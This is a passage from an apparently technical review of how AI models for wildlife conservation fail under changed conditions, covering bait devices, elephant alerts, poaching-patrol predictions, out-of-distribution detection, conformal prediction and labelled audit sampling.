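The same change makes the confidence score unreliable. At the first site, where the score is well calibrated, the odds that an animal with a score of 0.95 is a fox are 19 to 1. At the second site, quolls are 40 times as common relative to foxes, so the odds for an animal with the same score fall to 19 to 40, a 32% chance. A device that still acts at 0.95 would be wrong about two out of three animals with that score.

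If quolls were also missing from the training data, the 2% would be too low. At 10%, the loose setting would offer bait on 200 quoll visits. The strict setting also puts native animals at risk, because the foxes it misses can go on killing them. To find the right setting, land managers need to know how often look-alikes visit and how often the device mistakes them for targets. They can measure both by first running the device with the poison switched off.

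The South Australian trial recorded cat deaths, as intended, and no harm to native animals. The devices could plausibly harm quolls elsewhere, but that would need separate evidence. A device that fired at a native animal by mistake would not necessarily kill it. Some native animals in Western Australia, for example, have an unusually high tolerance for the poison commonly used against foxes and cats, because local plants contain it.

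### Alerts that arrive late or not at all

When a camera reports an elephant near a village, people can move out of its way or try to drive it off their crops. But much of Africa's forest has no mobile coverage. In Gabon, Whytock and colleagues attached a small computer to a camera trap to label images on the spot and send only the labels by satellite. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* gives the median delay for these alerts as 7.35 minutes.

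An elephant walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers about 610 metres in that time. If the camera were 500 metres from a village's fields and the elephant walked straight towards them, more than half of the alerts would arrive after the elephant did. The system would still be useful for learning which paths elephants use, or for sending a ranger team that needs an hour to arrive anyway.

Lost alerts are more dangerous than late ones because the recipient doesn't know that anything is missing. A satellite message may fail under dense trees, a battery may run out, or the software may read an image before it has fully arrived. The developer of Trap Tracker RT, a system that receives images over mobile networks, found this last problem in testing. An upload took 40 seconds, but an early version of the software read the image after one second, found no animal in the fragment and sent no alert. The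 software now waits until the file has stopped growing and, for ordinary photographs, until the end-of-file marker has arrived. If a photograph never arrives in full, the software processes what it has after five minutes.

With that correction, alerts in bench tests went out about six seconds after the upload finished. TrailGuard AI, which runs its model inside the camera, sends an alert about 30 seconds after the camera is triggered. Five organisations in Britain and Kenya use Trap Tracker RT for purposes that include reducing conflict between people and elephants. The bench tests measured speed, so they don't show whether the alerts prevented injuries or saved crops in those places.

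Speed is of little use if the model cannot identify the species. The same preprint compared four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. SpeciesNet identified the correct species in 53% of them, compared with 90% for DeepFaune-SSA, the regional model described earlier. SpeciesNet usually detected the animal, but it gave a species name in only 57% of images and a broader label in most of the rest. The other two models, which detect and identify animals in a single step, were correct only slightly more often than SpeciesNet (56% and 55%) and detected no animal in about a quarter of the images.

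A broader label is a sensible answer for someone who will look at the image later. In an alert system it can have the same effect as a miss. Trap Tracker RT sends an alert only when the label is on the project's watch-list and its confidence is high enough, by default at least 0.50. A rule for elephants would ignore an image labelled only as a mammal. (The 57% is an average over many species, and a large, distinctive animal such as an elephant may do better.)

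Warnings can be lost at each step between the camera and the village. Suppose that a camera photographs 90% of approaching elephants, the model recognises 90% of those, 90% of the alerts get through and 80% of these arrive in time. If the steps fail independently, the villagers receive a useful warning for only 58% of approaches. They could still be told, truthfully, that the model finds 90% of elephants, and people who used to post guards at night might reasonably stop because of that figure. An injury could follow, but none of these tests documented one, and the half-read image is evidence only of a failed alert.

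### Patrols that follow predicted poaching

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) is a poaching model that Milind Tambe's research group developed with park agencies and conservation organisations. It ranks the squares of a park map by how likely rangers are to find snares or other signs of poaching there.

The training data record what rangers found, which is not the same as what was there:

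chance of a find = chance of poaching × chance that rangers find the signs if they are there

The chance that rangers find a snare that is present is zero in squares they never enter and well below one elsewhere, because poachers hide snares in vegetation. If rangers find the snares on 40% of visits to a snared square, they will find nothing on three visits in a row about 22% of the time, and the square will look safe in their records.

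Rangers also rarely find signs of poaching. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) used data with up to 200 records without poaching for each record with it. Its method estimates how uncertain each prediction is, so that a square with few visits does not look as reliably safe as one that rangers have searched many times. The paper calculated that patrol plans based on these estimates would detect 30% more snares on average, but this figure comes from a model of past poaching, not a field count.

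#### What the field tests measured

The same team ran field tests in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. Rangers patrolled areas that PAWS had ranked at different levels of risk, but they did not know the rankings, so they could not search harder where the model predicted snares. They found more signs of poaching per unit of effort in the areas ranked as high risk. An earlier test over several months in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area had also supported the predictions.

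These are good tests of a ranking. The Cambodian result is particularly useful because Srepok differs from the Ugandan parks in its vegetation, animals and patrol history. But the team trained a separate model for each park, so the tests do not show that a model trained in Uganda would work in Cambodia.

Removing a snare has a direct benefit because it can no longer catch an animal. To find out whether patrols guided by PAWS reduce poaching over a whole park, researchers would have to compare parks or areas with and without the predictions, and measure animal deaths or populations as well as snares. Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, recommend methods of causal inference for cases where a randomised trial would be too expensive or impossible. They also note that most conservation areas lack money, staff and equipment.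 These shortages may leave an agency with no patrols to spare for a comparison group.

#### How an area can drop out of sight

Patrols change the data the model learns from next, and they can also change where poachers go. For example, in a hypothetical park with two valleys, poachers keep 60 snares in the northern valley and 40 in the southern one. Rangers have ten patrol days a month, and each day they find 2% of the snares in the valley they visit. The model ranks the northern valley higher, so the rangers spend all ten days there and find 12 snares.

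The poachers notice and move 40 of their snares south, leaving 20 in the north and 80 in the south. For simplicity, suppose that they also replace whatever the rangers remove. The next month, the rangers spend ten days in the north and find only four snares.

| | Before the poachers move | After they move |
|---|---|---|
| Snares in the north | 60 | 20 |
| Snares in the south | 40 | 80 |
| Snares found, with all patrols in the north | 12 | 4 |
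| Snares that stay in place | 88 | 96 |

The patrol log shows a fall of two thirds, which a manager could easily mistake for success against poaching even though the animals are in slightly more danger than before. The model receives new data only from the north, so its estimate for the south is still based on data from when fewer poachers worked there.

Real parks are more complicated than this. Some poachers may give up when they meet patrols, in which case the fall in finds would reflect a real fall in poaching. PAWS also accounts for past patrol effort, so it does not treat a lack of patrols as a lack of poaching, but this correction requires at least some patrols in the area. A method that estimates uncertainty can flag the southern valley as poorly known, but a manager who sends every patrol to the squares with the highest predicted risk will never act on the flag.

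Xu and colleagues describe good management as a cycle of monitoring, planning and action that accounts for feedback between decisions and their outcomes. For a poaching model, this means some patrols have to gather information even when they are unlikely to find the most snares. If the rangers in the example had spent two of their ten days in the south, they would have found about three snares in each valley. The total would still have been low, but rates of 1.6 snares a day in the south and 0.4 in the north would have been enough to suggest that the poachers had moved.

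The field tests documented no case of poachers moving into an unwatched area and killing more animals there. The danger is still credible, because the feedback loop follows from how the data are collected. Proving it in a particular park would require patrolling the places the model rates as safe.

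## Detecting unfamiliar conditions before any labels exist

Goldwind learned about the blind spot in its Tasmanian forest from dead eagles. Other projects can sometimes get an earlier warning by comparing the data a model receives in use with its training data. The comparison needs no labels for the new data, so a project can start on its first day. (It would not have saved those eagles, because the cameras never recorded them.)

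Such comparisons measure how unfamiliar the data are, not how often the model is wrong. For DeepFaune-SSA, the regional recogniser in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, nine in ten alarms would have been unnecessary if every image unlike its training data had triggered one. The sardine models, however, failed during the heatwave even in water of familiar temperatures. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine a model's accuracy, so every method misses some kind of shift. Each also raises alarms when the model is working as well as before.

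### Conditions outside the training range

*The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which scores each map square by how similar its conditions are to those at the training sites. The calculation treats each variable separately. Let min and max be the variable's lowest and highest training values, p its value in the square being scored, and f the percentage of training sites with a value below p.

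| Position of p | Score for the variable |
|---|---|
| f = 0 | 100 × (p − min) ÷ (max − min) |
| f above 0, up to 50 | 2 × f |
| f above 50, below 100 | 2 × (100 − f) |
| f = 100 | 100 × (max − p) ÷ (max − min) |

The MESS value of the square is the lowest of its scores. Suppose the training sites range from 10°C to 20°C and a new square is at 23°C. Its temperature score is 100 × (20 − 23) ÷ 10, or −30, so its MESS value cannot be higher than that. Unusual places within the training range score lower than common ones, according to the manual for GRASS's *r.mess*, a tool in free mapping software. For example, a square at 19°C that is warmer than 96% of the training sites has a temperature score of 8. Another free tool, ENMeval's *similarity*, also maps which variable is furthest from its training range. This helps planners, who may worry about unfamiliar rainfall but not about a variable the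 species hardly responds to.

Negative MESS values are common when there are few training sites, even in familiar conditions. If a new square comes from the same conditions as n training sites, its value for each variable is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. Only the lowest and highest ranks lie outside the training range, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 ÷ (n + 1) for each variable. With 100 sites and ten unrelated variables, about 18% of ordinary squares would get a negative MESS value. With nine sites and five unrelated variables, 67% would. Most of the target frogs in the Amazon study had fewer than ten records, so some of the unfamiliar conditions that Carneiro and colleagues found in the reserves may only reflect the small number of records.

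### Familiar values in new combinations

MESS misses new combinations of familiar values because it scores each variable separately. In the earlier salamander example, a warm, dry square would get a positive MESS value, although all the warm training sites were wet.

*Here be dragons* (Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber, 2014) describes ExDet, a tool that also checks for unusual combinations of variables when each variable is within its training range. ExDet first adds up how far each variable lies outside its range. If all of them are inside, it calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the map square and the average training site, which takes into account how the variables usually vary together. It flags the square if this distance is greater than that of the most remote training site.

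Suppose temperature and rainfall have a correlation of 0.9 across the training sites. A square that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both temperature and rainfall has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.5. An equally warm square that is 1.5 standard deviations drier than average has a distance of 6.7. If the largest distance among the training sites is 3.5, ExDet would flag only the dry square.

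A square with conditions like those at the training sites will be farther from the average than all n sites only about once in n + 1 times, so with 100 sites this check falsely flags roughly 1% of such squares. It works best when the training sites' conditions, plotted together, form a single, roughly oval cloud. If some sites are in cold valleys and the rest are on hot plains, a square with intermediate conditions is close to the average and passes, even though no training site resembles it.

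Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, dealt with such gaps by measuring the distance to the nearest training site instead of the average one. They also gave more weight to the variables on which the model relies. The developer puts all variables on a common scale, multiplies each by its importance in the model, and calculates:

dissimilarity index = distance to nearest training site ÷ average distance between training sites

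To set a threshold, the developer calculates the same index for every training site, measuring distances only to sites in other parts of the cross-validation split. The threshold is the highest of these values after removing outliers, which are more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. For example, if the quartiles are 0.10 and 0.26, the threshold can be at most 0.26 + 1.5 × 0.16 = 0.50, so a square with an index of 0.60 is too dissimilar. The squares within the threshold make up the area of applicability, where the error measured in cross-validation should hold on average.

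The threshold is set so that few training sites exceed it, so false alarms should be rare in squares that resemble those sites. But the rate depends on how the developer splits the data. A random split puts neighbouring sites in different parts, which lowers the threshold and causes more alarms, while a split into large blocks raises it. Two developers with the same records could therefore draw different areas of applicability. The weights can also make the check miss unfamiliar conditions. If every training site had plenty of water, the model may give rainfall little importance, and a desert square could pass without an alarm.

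MESS, ExDet and the dissimilarity index would all miss the concept shift in the hawk example, because the inputs stay the same. They would probably have flagged much of the warm water in the California heatwave, even though the larval anchovy models still predicted reasonably well there.

### Scores for a single photograph or sound

An image recogniser turns a photograph into hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features, rather than a short list of variables like temperature and rainfall. It uses these features to calculate a raw score, or logit, for each label. Many sound recognisers do the same with a spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's pitch changes over time, so developers can use the same out-of-distribution scores for images and sounds.

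The simplest of these is the recogniser's ordinary confidence score, which most models calculate with a formula called softmax:

probability of a label = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all labels

The maximum softmax score is the highest of these probabilities, and a project can treat any image that scores below a threshold as unfamiliar. The score depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 8, 2 and 1 give the top label a probability of 99.7%, and so do logits of 3, −3 and −4, although the network's response is much weaker. An energy score keeps this information:

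energy = −ln(sum of e^(logit) over all labels)

The energy is about −8 for the strong response and −3 for the weak one, and a higher energy means a less familiar image. Other scores use the features directly, measuring how far a new image's features are from the nearest species average in the training data or from the features of the most similar training images.

Users set the rate of harmless alarms through the threshold. If they choose one that flags 5% of familiar images, they can expect 50 alarms per 1,000 images while conditions stay the same. The rate can rise when fog or a dirty lens makes known species look unusual, or when heavy rain makes them sound unusual on a recorder. Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, give the example of a model trained on daylight photographs that receives infrared images at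 night. The animals still belong to known species, so rejecting them as unknown would be a mistake.

### Tests with species missing from training

Single-image scores work worst on unknown species that closely resemble known ones. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CUBE* that an unknown insect may share its wing shape, texture and colours with a known species, so the model can confidently misidentify it as that species. Many methods assume that unknown species differ greatly from all known ones, which is more likely to be true of a beetle in a moth survey than of an unknown moth.

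CUBE instead learns a separate boundary around each known species. During training, it uses images of extra species that are not among the labels. For each extra image, it finds the few known species the image most resembles and trains the model to reject the image as a member of those species. After training, it also checks whether a new photograph is closer to one of the extra species than to the known species the model predicted.

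Tan and colleagues tested it on moth images from *Open-Insect*, a benchmark by Chen, Lang and colleagues (2025). The Central American part has 636 known species and several groups of unknown ones. The table gives the AUC for separating known from unknown species, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Unknown moths from the region | Australian moths | Insects and spiders other than moths |
|---|---|---|---|
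| Feature distance (Mahalanobis++) | 88.0 | 88.7 | 97.4 |
| Extra species as additional labels | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| CUBE | 95.8 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| CUBE with location | 96.0 | 99.7 | 99.5 |

Every method in the table did worst on unknown moths from the region, the group a local survey is most likely to meet. Most of the improvement over feature distance came from training with extra species, which Chen and colleagues had already proposed. CUBE added less than a point for each moth group. Chen and colleagues also tested 38 methods and found that maximum softmax and its derivatives remained a strong baseline, so a project without extra training images can reasonably start with the confidence score it already has.

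A more realistic test used 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 moth species absent from training. Nearly 60 of these may be new to science, judging by their DNA. CUBE's AUC was 96.1, as high as in the main test. But to catch 95% of the unknown moths, a user would have to accept false alarms on 16.1% of the known ones. This assumes that the study treats unknown species as the target, as its other figures suggest. The benchmark has 18,163 test images of known species, so there would be about 2,900 false alarms and 187 correct ones, or one correct alarm in every 17. An entomologist looking for new species might be willing to check 3,100 photographs, but a small reserve that wants a warning about an invasive moth would probably stop reading the alerts.

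Adding location to CUBE helped most with the Australian moths, because their coordinates identify them as unfamiliar. Adding location slightly lowered the AUC on the Panamanian photographs, to 95.7, and raised the false-alarm rate to 19.5%.

*TerraIncognita* (2025) notes a related weakness in large models that match images with text: they are biased towards the limited list of names a user gives them. It also cites a model that combined images with DNA barcodes and did well at both naming known insects and detecting unseen ones. DNA could help tell look-alikes apart, but it requires a physical sample, which a camera trap does not collect.

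#### Rare newcomers and lost buffalo

Rare species are easy to miss even when a detector has many chances. In *Scout*, Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan (2026) tested a small model that runs inside a camera and sends unfamiliar images to a large model, GPT-5, for identification. They replayed images from 30 camera locations in the order the cameras took them. A false alarm uses only the energy of an upload, so a user can tolerate many of them. When GPT-5 names a new species, Scout collects public photographs of it, pastes the animals onto backgrounds from the site and retrains the small model.

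In New Hampshire, the new species that Scout discovered appeared an average of 20 times, and those it missed appeared three times. Having more chances to detect a species would produce roughly this difference. If a detector flags one in five images of an unknown species, independently for each image, it will miss a species with three images about half the time and one with 20 images about 1% of the time. An animal that has just arrived in an area, or has nearly disappeared from it, may appear in only three images.

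Rules that reject images of unknown species also reject some images of known ones. Huo and colleagues tested a model for ten groups of African animals, which correctly identified 86% of buffalo images and 89% of rhino images without a rejection rule. With a rule based on maximum softmax, those figures fell to 58% and 65%. Their own method compares the classifier's probabilities with probabilities calculated from feature distances, and rejects an image when the two disagree or are uncertain. With this method, the figure was 78% for both animals. If a project discards rejected images, it could mistake the missing buffalo images for a decline in buffalo. Having a person review the rejected images avoids this but takes more time.

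The best rejection method differed between regions. PostMax had the highest AUC for the African model, 94.2, but only 80.6 for a Swedish one. NNGuide was best for the Swedish model, at 97.8, and scored 92.9 for the African one. Maximum softmax scored 93.1 for the African model and 91.2 for the Swedish one, within 7 points of the best method each time. Huo and colleagues removed very dark and very bright photographs from their data, so the results provide little evidence about the night images in their own example.

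The network that supplies the image features can matter more than the score used to flag unfamiliar animals. Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained classifiers for elephant, buffalo, lion, leopard and rhino, which devices near villages might have to recognise. They then tested how well various scores separated these animals from six others, including cheetahs and wildebeest. With features from a network trained on ordinary web photographs, maximum softmax, energy and distance to the nearest images had AUCs of 74, 75 and 74, and the best method reached 82. With features from SpeciesNet, no method exceeded 59.

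SpeciesNet probably performs better than that result suggests. The classifier built on its features recognised only 8% of lions, so the team may have used them incorrectly. But the result shows that a rejection method can be almost useless on one network and helpful on another, so a project would have to test its own combination of method and network.

Even a perfect detector of unknown species would miss a model's failures on known ones. Rastikerdar and colleagues tested SpeciesNet on images in which every species was on its list of labels. They found that it was 93.7% accurate at Serengeti sites represented in its training data, but 69.2% accurate at Nkhotakota, in Malawi, which was not represented.

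### Testing a whole batch

A slight change may be impossible to detect in one image but obvious in 500. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) evaluated statistical tests that compare a batch of new data with a batch of reference data. Images contain too many pixels to test directly, so the researchers first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The outputs of an already trained classifier, which a wildlife project has anyway, worked best overall for this.

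One common test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. Suppose 20% of the reference images and 32% of the new ones have a confidence score below 0.80, and the gap is smaller at every other score. The test statistic is then 0.12. If the test allows a 5% rate of harmless alarms, the limit for two batches of equal size is about:

1.36 × √(2 ÷ number of images in each batch)

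With 100 images in each batch, the limit is 0.19, so the test would miss the change. With 500, the limit is 0.086, and the test raises an alarm. With 10,000, it is 0.019, and a trivial change in lighting could trigger an alarm. Larger batches therefore let the test detect smaller differences, including some that do not affect accuracy.

Even if the false alarm rate is correctly set at 5%, a project that runs the test daily on each of 50 cameras would get over 900 false alarms a year. Testing 20 independent outputs at once gives a 64% chance of at least one false result. The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% by 20, and Rabanser and colleagues made a similar correction for their separate tests. Camera traps can cause further false alarms because the formula assumes independent images, and one herd of zebras resting in front of a camera can fill a batch with near-copies. Taking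 one image per visit and comparing the same season in different years would remove some of these alarms.

A test on the classifier's outputs misses any change that doesn't affect those outputs, such as a new species that the model confidently mistakes for a common one. Rare changes are also hard to detect. If a new species appears in 1% of images, it can move the cumulative curve by at most 0.01, and each batch needs about 37,000 images before the limit falls that low. Batch tests are better suited to detecting a moved camera, a software update or a change of season than the arrival of the first few foxes on an island.

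### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A batch test can detect a change, but a manager also wants to know how much accuracy the model has lost. Garg and colleagues, whose impossibility result appeared earlier, proposed a way to estimate this, called average thresholded confidence. The developer uses labelled data from the old conditions to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate on those data. The share of new images below the same threshold is the estimated new error rate.

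For example, a recogniser is wrong on 10% of 1,000 labelled test images, and 10% of the 1,000 have a confidence score below 0.62. At a new site, 25% of images score below 0.62, so the estimated accuracy is 75%. The estimate is correct as long as the share of images below the threshold equals the share the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same images. In tests on several kinds of image and text data, Garg and colleagues found this estimate considerably more accurate than those from earlier methods.

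The method depends on confidence falling as errors rise. It would count as correct the bobcat that Beery and colleagues' classifier labelled as a domestic cat with an average confidence of 0.82. If a new site has many animals that are misclassified this confidently, the estimated accuracy may not fall. With night images, the model may become less confident but still be right, and the estimate would then show a loss of accuracy that has not occurred.

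When conditions haven't changed, the rate of false alarms depends mostly on sample size. With 400 independent images and a true error rate of 10%, the estimated error rate will usually fall between 7% and 13%, so an alarm set at 15% would rarely go off by chance. Under a real shift, nobody can calculate the false alarm rate in advance, because it depends on how the shift affects the model's confidence. The estimate is also an average over all images, so even a perfect estimate would have hidden most of the drop in performance on rare species at new iWildCam cameras.

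### Sets of possible labels

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by giving several labels for one image. Conformal prediction chooses each set of labels so that, across images, the sets contain the correct label at a stated rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier and needs a few hundred labelled images held out from training.

In the usual version, the developer scores each of these calibration images as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. With 300 images and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 271st lowest score. If that score is 0.97, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 0.03. For example, if the model assigns 0.70 to leopard, 0.20 to cheetah, 0.06 to serval and 0.02 to genet, the set is leopard, cheetah and serval.

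The 90% guarantee holds if the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, even if the model is poor, though its sets will need to be larger. The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. At a new camera, the model may often give the correct label a probability below 0.03, and the cutoff will exclude it. The set does not necessarily get larger when this happens, because the model may give a wrong label a high probability.

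*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to correct the prediction sets without labels from the new site. It gives more weight to calibration images whose scores resemble those at the new site, then recalculates the cutoff. The new site's scores can't be calculated directly because each depends on the image's correct label, which is unknown. But the model gives a probability for every label, so the correct label's score must lie between the lowest and highest possible scores for that image. Over many images, these lowest and highest scores give two distribution curves, and the true curve lies between them.

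The method uses the curves to calculate an upper limit on the coverage gap, the difference between promised and actual coverage, averaged over all possible targets. It then adjusts the weights to minimize this limit. The distance between curves is defined using optimal transport, and here it equals the area between them. A variant replaces the extremes with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities and labels drawn at random. The resulting curves usually enclose the true one more tightly, but without a guarantee.

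The table shows results on iWildCam for a 90% target, using 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new conditions. Coverage is the share of sets that contained the correct label. In the last two columns, the researchers also changed how common each species was.

| Method | Coverage | Labels per set | Coverage, with label shift | Labels per set, with label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
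| No correction | 79.6% | 24.4 | 82.5% | 20.8 |
| Importance weights | 80.3% | 25.8 | 80.1% | 16.4 |
| Optimal transport, extreme scores | 85.2% | 37.5 | 83.1% | 22.1 |
| Optimal transport, drawn labels | 88.2% | 46.2 | 88.2% | 33.5 |
| Best achievable, using new labels | 90.0% | 51.6 | 90.2% | 43.7 |

Without correction, about one set in five omitted the correct label, twice the target rate. The better version of the method recovered 8.6 of the 10.4 percentage points of lost coverage, or 5.7 of 7.7 with the added label shift. The version with extreme scores recovered almost nothing when label shift was added. The gains reported in the paper's text are somewhat larger than those in this table. Importance weights, which should work under covariate shift, barely helped or made coverage slightly worse, probably because they are hard to estimate from so few images. Another published correction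 lowered coverage to 67.7% and increased the average set size to 110 labels.

The corrected sets are more reliable but hardly usable for identifying animals, because a ranger gains little from a list of 46 species. A project could treat large sets as an alarm and send those images to a person, but the sets averaged 24 labels even before correction, so many alarms would probably be for images whose top label was right. Conformal prediction with a 90% target also omits the correct label from one set in ten by design, even when conditions have not changed.

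The 90% is an average over all images, so it can hide failures on rare species. If common species make up 91% of images and their sets contain the correct species 95% of the time, overall coverage is still 90% when the sets for rare species do so only 40% of the time. No set, however large, can include a species that is absent from the label list. And because the optimal-transport method uses only the model's scores from the new site, it cannot correct for a concept shift that leaves those scores unchanged.

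The correction can also worsen the sets' coverage when there is little or no shift, so the paper advises checking for a shift first, possibly with unlabelled data. It reports useful gains from as few as 30 images from each side. With that many images, however, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would raise an alarm only if the gap were about 0.35 or more, so a project with so little data could easily miss a shift that would justify the correction.

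## Checking a deployed model with labelled samples and acting on the result

Unlabelled data can show that conditions have changed. To find out how often a model is now wrong, people have to label some of the data it processes. A project can organise this as a routine with five steps:

1. Run the model without acting on its output, and keep the existing protection in place.
2. Draw an audit sample, meaning deployment data chosen by a stated rule, and have people label it.
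3. Track the model's error rate on these samples over time.
4. Set in advance the error rate that will raise an alarm.
5. Choose in advance a fallback, the protective action that takes over after an alarm.

### The trial run

The Manzana wind farm ran a trial of this kind for a year, in which its cameras recorded orders to stop the turbines but did not carry them out. Such a trial has to take place at the site where the model will be used, because a good score elsewhere is weak evidence. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, advise testing a model again before each transfer. They also recommend setting the required performance in advance, ideally with the people who will use the output. Otherwise a project may be tempted to accept whatever score the model gets. The port in the earlier whale example would need a recall of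 at least 0.80, because its seasonal closure already covered 80% of approaches.

Labelling recorded images can reveal errors only on animals the device recorded. The cameras in the Tasmanian forest never photographed the eagles that approached behind the trees, so no audit of their images could have found the blind spot. A trial therefore also needs a separate source of sightings, such as observers who can see the areas hidden from the cameras. If observers watch 60 eagles fly close to the turbines and the system reacts to 51 of them, its recall is about 85%. The observers will miss some birds, but this does not distort the estimate unless they tend to miss the same ones as the cameras.

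### Why checking the reports is not enough

Many projects check only the images in which the model reported something, because that is the quickest way to find mistakes. Suppose a model reports a species in 200 images and staff confirm 190 of them. Its precision is 0.95, but the remaining images might contain 10 missed animals or 500. Its recall would be 0.95 in the first case and 0.28 in the second, and staff could not tell which from the 200 images they checked.

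Fang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, describe a monitoring system designed for this problem. It ran at 18 salmon rivers on the Pacific coast of North America from April to November 2025. The sites have no mains power, and a satellite link uses far more energy than the camera, so software on the device scores each video clip and sends mainly those likely to interest the experts. If the experts saw only these clips, they would probably miss relevant ones with low scores. The system therefore reserves a fixed share of each upload for "sentinel" clips. It picks some at random within each viewing condition, such as clear water, murky water or glare, and others because the software's estimate of its own error is high. The random clips can serve as an audit sample. The uncertain ones help to find problems, but they would exaggerate the overall error rate if included in that sample.

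Storage rules can make an audit impossible. The British Bat Survey, which Ammar and colleagues present as a model of good practice, has ecologists verify the software's identifications, particularly for rare or difficult species, and stores audio selectively to save resources. If a project deletes every recording in which the software detected nothing, it can never find out which bats the software missed. Setting aside a random sample before deleting the rest would avoid this and use little storage. For models that run inside a device, Ammar and colleagues call for minimum logging, rules on how long to keep data, and a record of what the device discarded.

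### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose a project wants evidence that its recogniser misses fewer than 5% of the animals of one species. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of missing none of n randomly sampled animals would be 0.95^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. If the recogniser misses none of 59 randomly sampled animals, the result therefore supports a miss rate below 5%, at 95% confidence.

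The 59 animals are hard to find when the species is rare. If 0.5% of images show the species, people have to label about 11,800 random images on average to find that many, and about 14,500 to be 95% sure of doing so. Requiring a perfect result would also fail many good models. A recogniser that misses only 2% of animals would miss at least one of the 59 about 70% of the time. Allowing a few misses would fail fewer good models, but people would have to label more images.

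| Misses allowed | Animals needed | Random images to label | Chance that a model with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 11,800 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 18,600 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 24,800 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 36,200 | 70% |

These numbers are valid only if the animals are sampled independently. Fifty-nine photographs of one resting herd count as roughly one observation, so the sample should include at most one image from each visit. A looser requirement needs far fewer samples. The port needs evidence that the miss rate is below 20%, and 14 whales without a miss would be enough.

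False alarms are easier to audit than missed animals because most projects have plenty of empty images. At the Texas watering points, the share of empty images in which the classifier reported an animal rose from 4% to 22% in two years. An audit of 100 empty images, with an alert at ten false reports, would have detected this rise almost every time and raised an unnecessary alert less than 1% of the time at the old rate. Over the same period, the share of animals found fell from 87% to 81%. Even an 80% chance of detecting that drop would have required about 220 labelled animals. A project that audits only what is easiest to measure could therefore learn very little about missed animals.

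### Fewer labels through better sampling

A project can label fewer images by dividing them into groups and sampling most heavily from the groups likely to contain the species. Suppose a season produces 100,000 images, 500 of which show a certain cat species, and the model detects 450 of those. The project sorts the images by the model's output and labels 4,400 of them as follows.

| Group | Images | Images with the cat | Images labelled | Images each label represents |
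|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as the cat | 1,445 | 450 | 400 | 3.6 |
| Not reported, but the cat is among the model's top five labels | 8,555 | 45 | 2,000 | 4.3 |
| All others | 90,000 | 5 | 2,000 | 45 |

The staff do not know the values in the third column, so they estimate them by multiplying the number of cat images they find in each group by the number in the last column. To estimate recall, they divide the estimate for the first group by the total for all three. The typical error of this recall estimate is about 3.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of 11,800 images would have a typical error of 3.9 points, so the grouped sample is slightly more precise with less than 40% of the labels.

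The saving is smaller for a project that needs a guarantee. The 2,000 labels in the last group will usually include no cats, but there could still be as many as 135 missed cats among the group's 90,000 images. If the model has started to confidently mistake the cat for something else, the missed images will be in this group, where each label represents more images than in any other. It would be unwise to stop sampling the group just because the first few audits found no cats there.

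Active sampling uses the results so far to choose the next image to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose among several available models. The method, CODA, first treats the models' combined prediction for each image as the probable answer, and uses this to estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes. A person then labels the image expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, and CODA updates its estimates and repeats the process. Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best accuracy with fewer than 25 labels over half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels over 80% of the time.

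CODA could help a park choose a recogniser for its own cameras in an afternoon, but it does not replace the sample of 59 animals, because the most accurate candidate may still miss half of a rare species. It also ranks models by overall accuracy, which depends mostly on common species. A related approach, active testing, estimates the error of a single model. It weights each label by how likely the method was to select that image, much like the last column of the table. Kay and colleagues note that these estimates vary widely until people have labelled many images.

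Images chosen for training cannot replace an audit sample. *A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* applies active learning to camera traps. In this method, a person labels the images expected to improve the model most, developers retrain it, and the cycle repeats. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *A model-agnostic active learning approach for animal detection from camera traps*, adapted the idea for animal detectors whose inner workings the user cannot access. They choose images that the detector is uncertain about and that differ from one another. An error rate measured only on such images would probably be too high, and it could change from month to month only because the selection changed.

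### Checking continuously without constant false alarms

An audit every season may be too slow for a system that protects animals daily, but testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If a project runs a separate test each week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeatedly testing the same growing set of labels also raises this chance, though more slowly.

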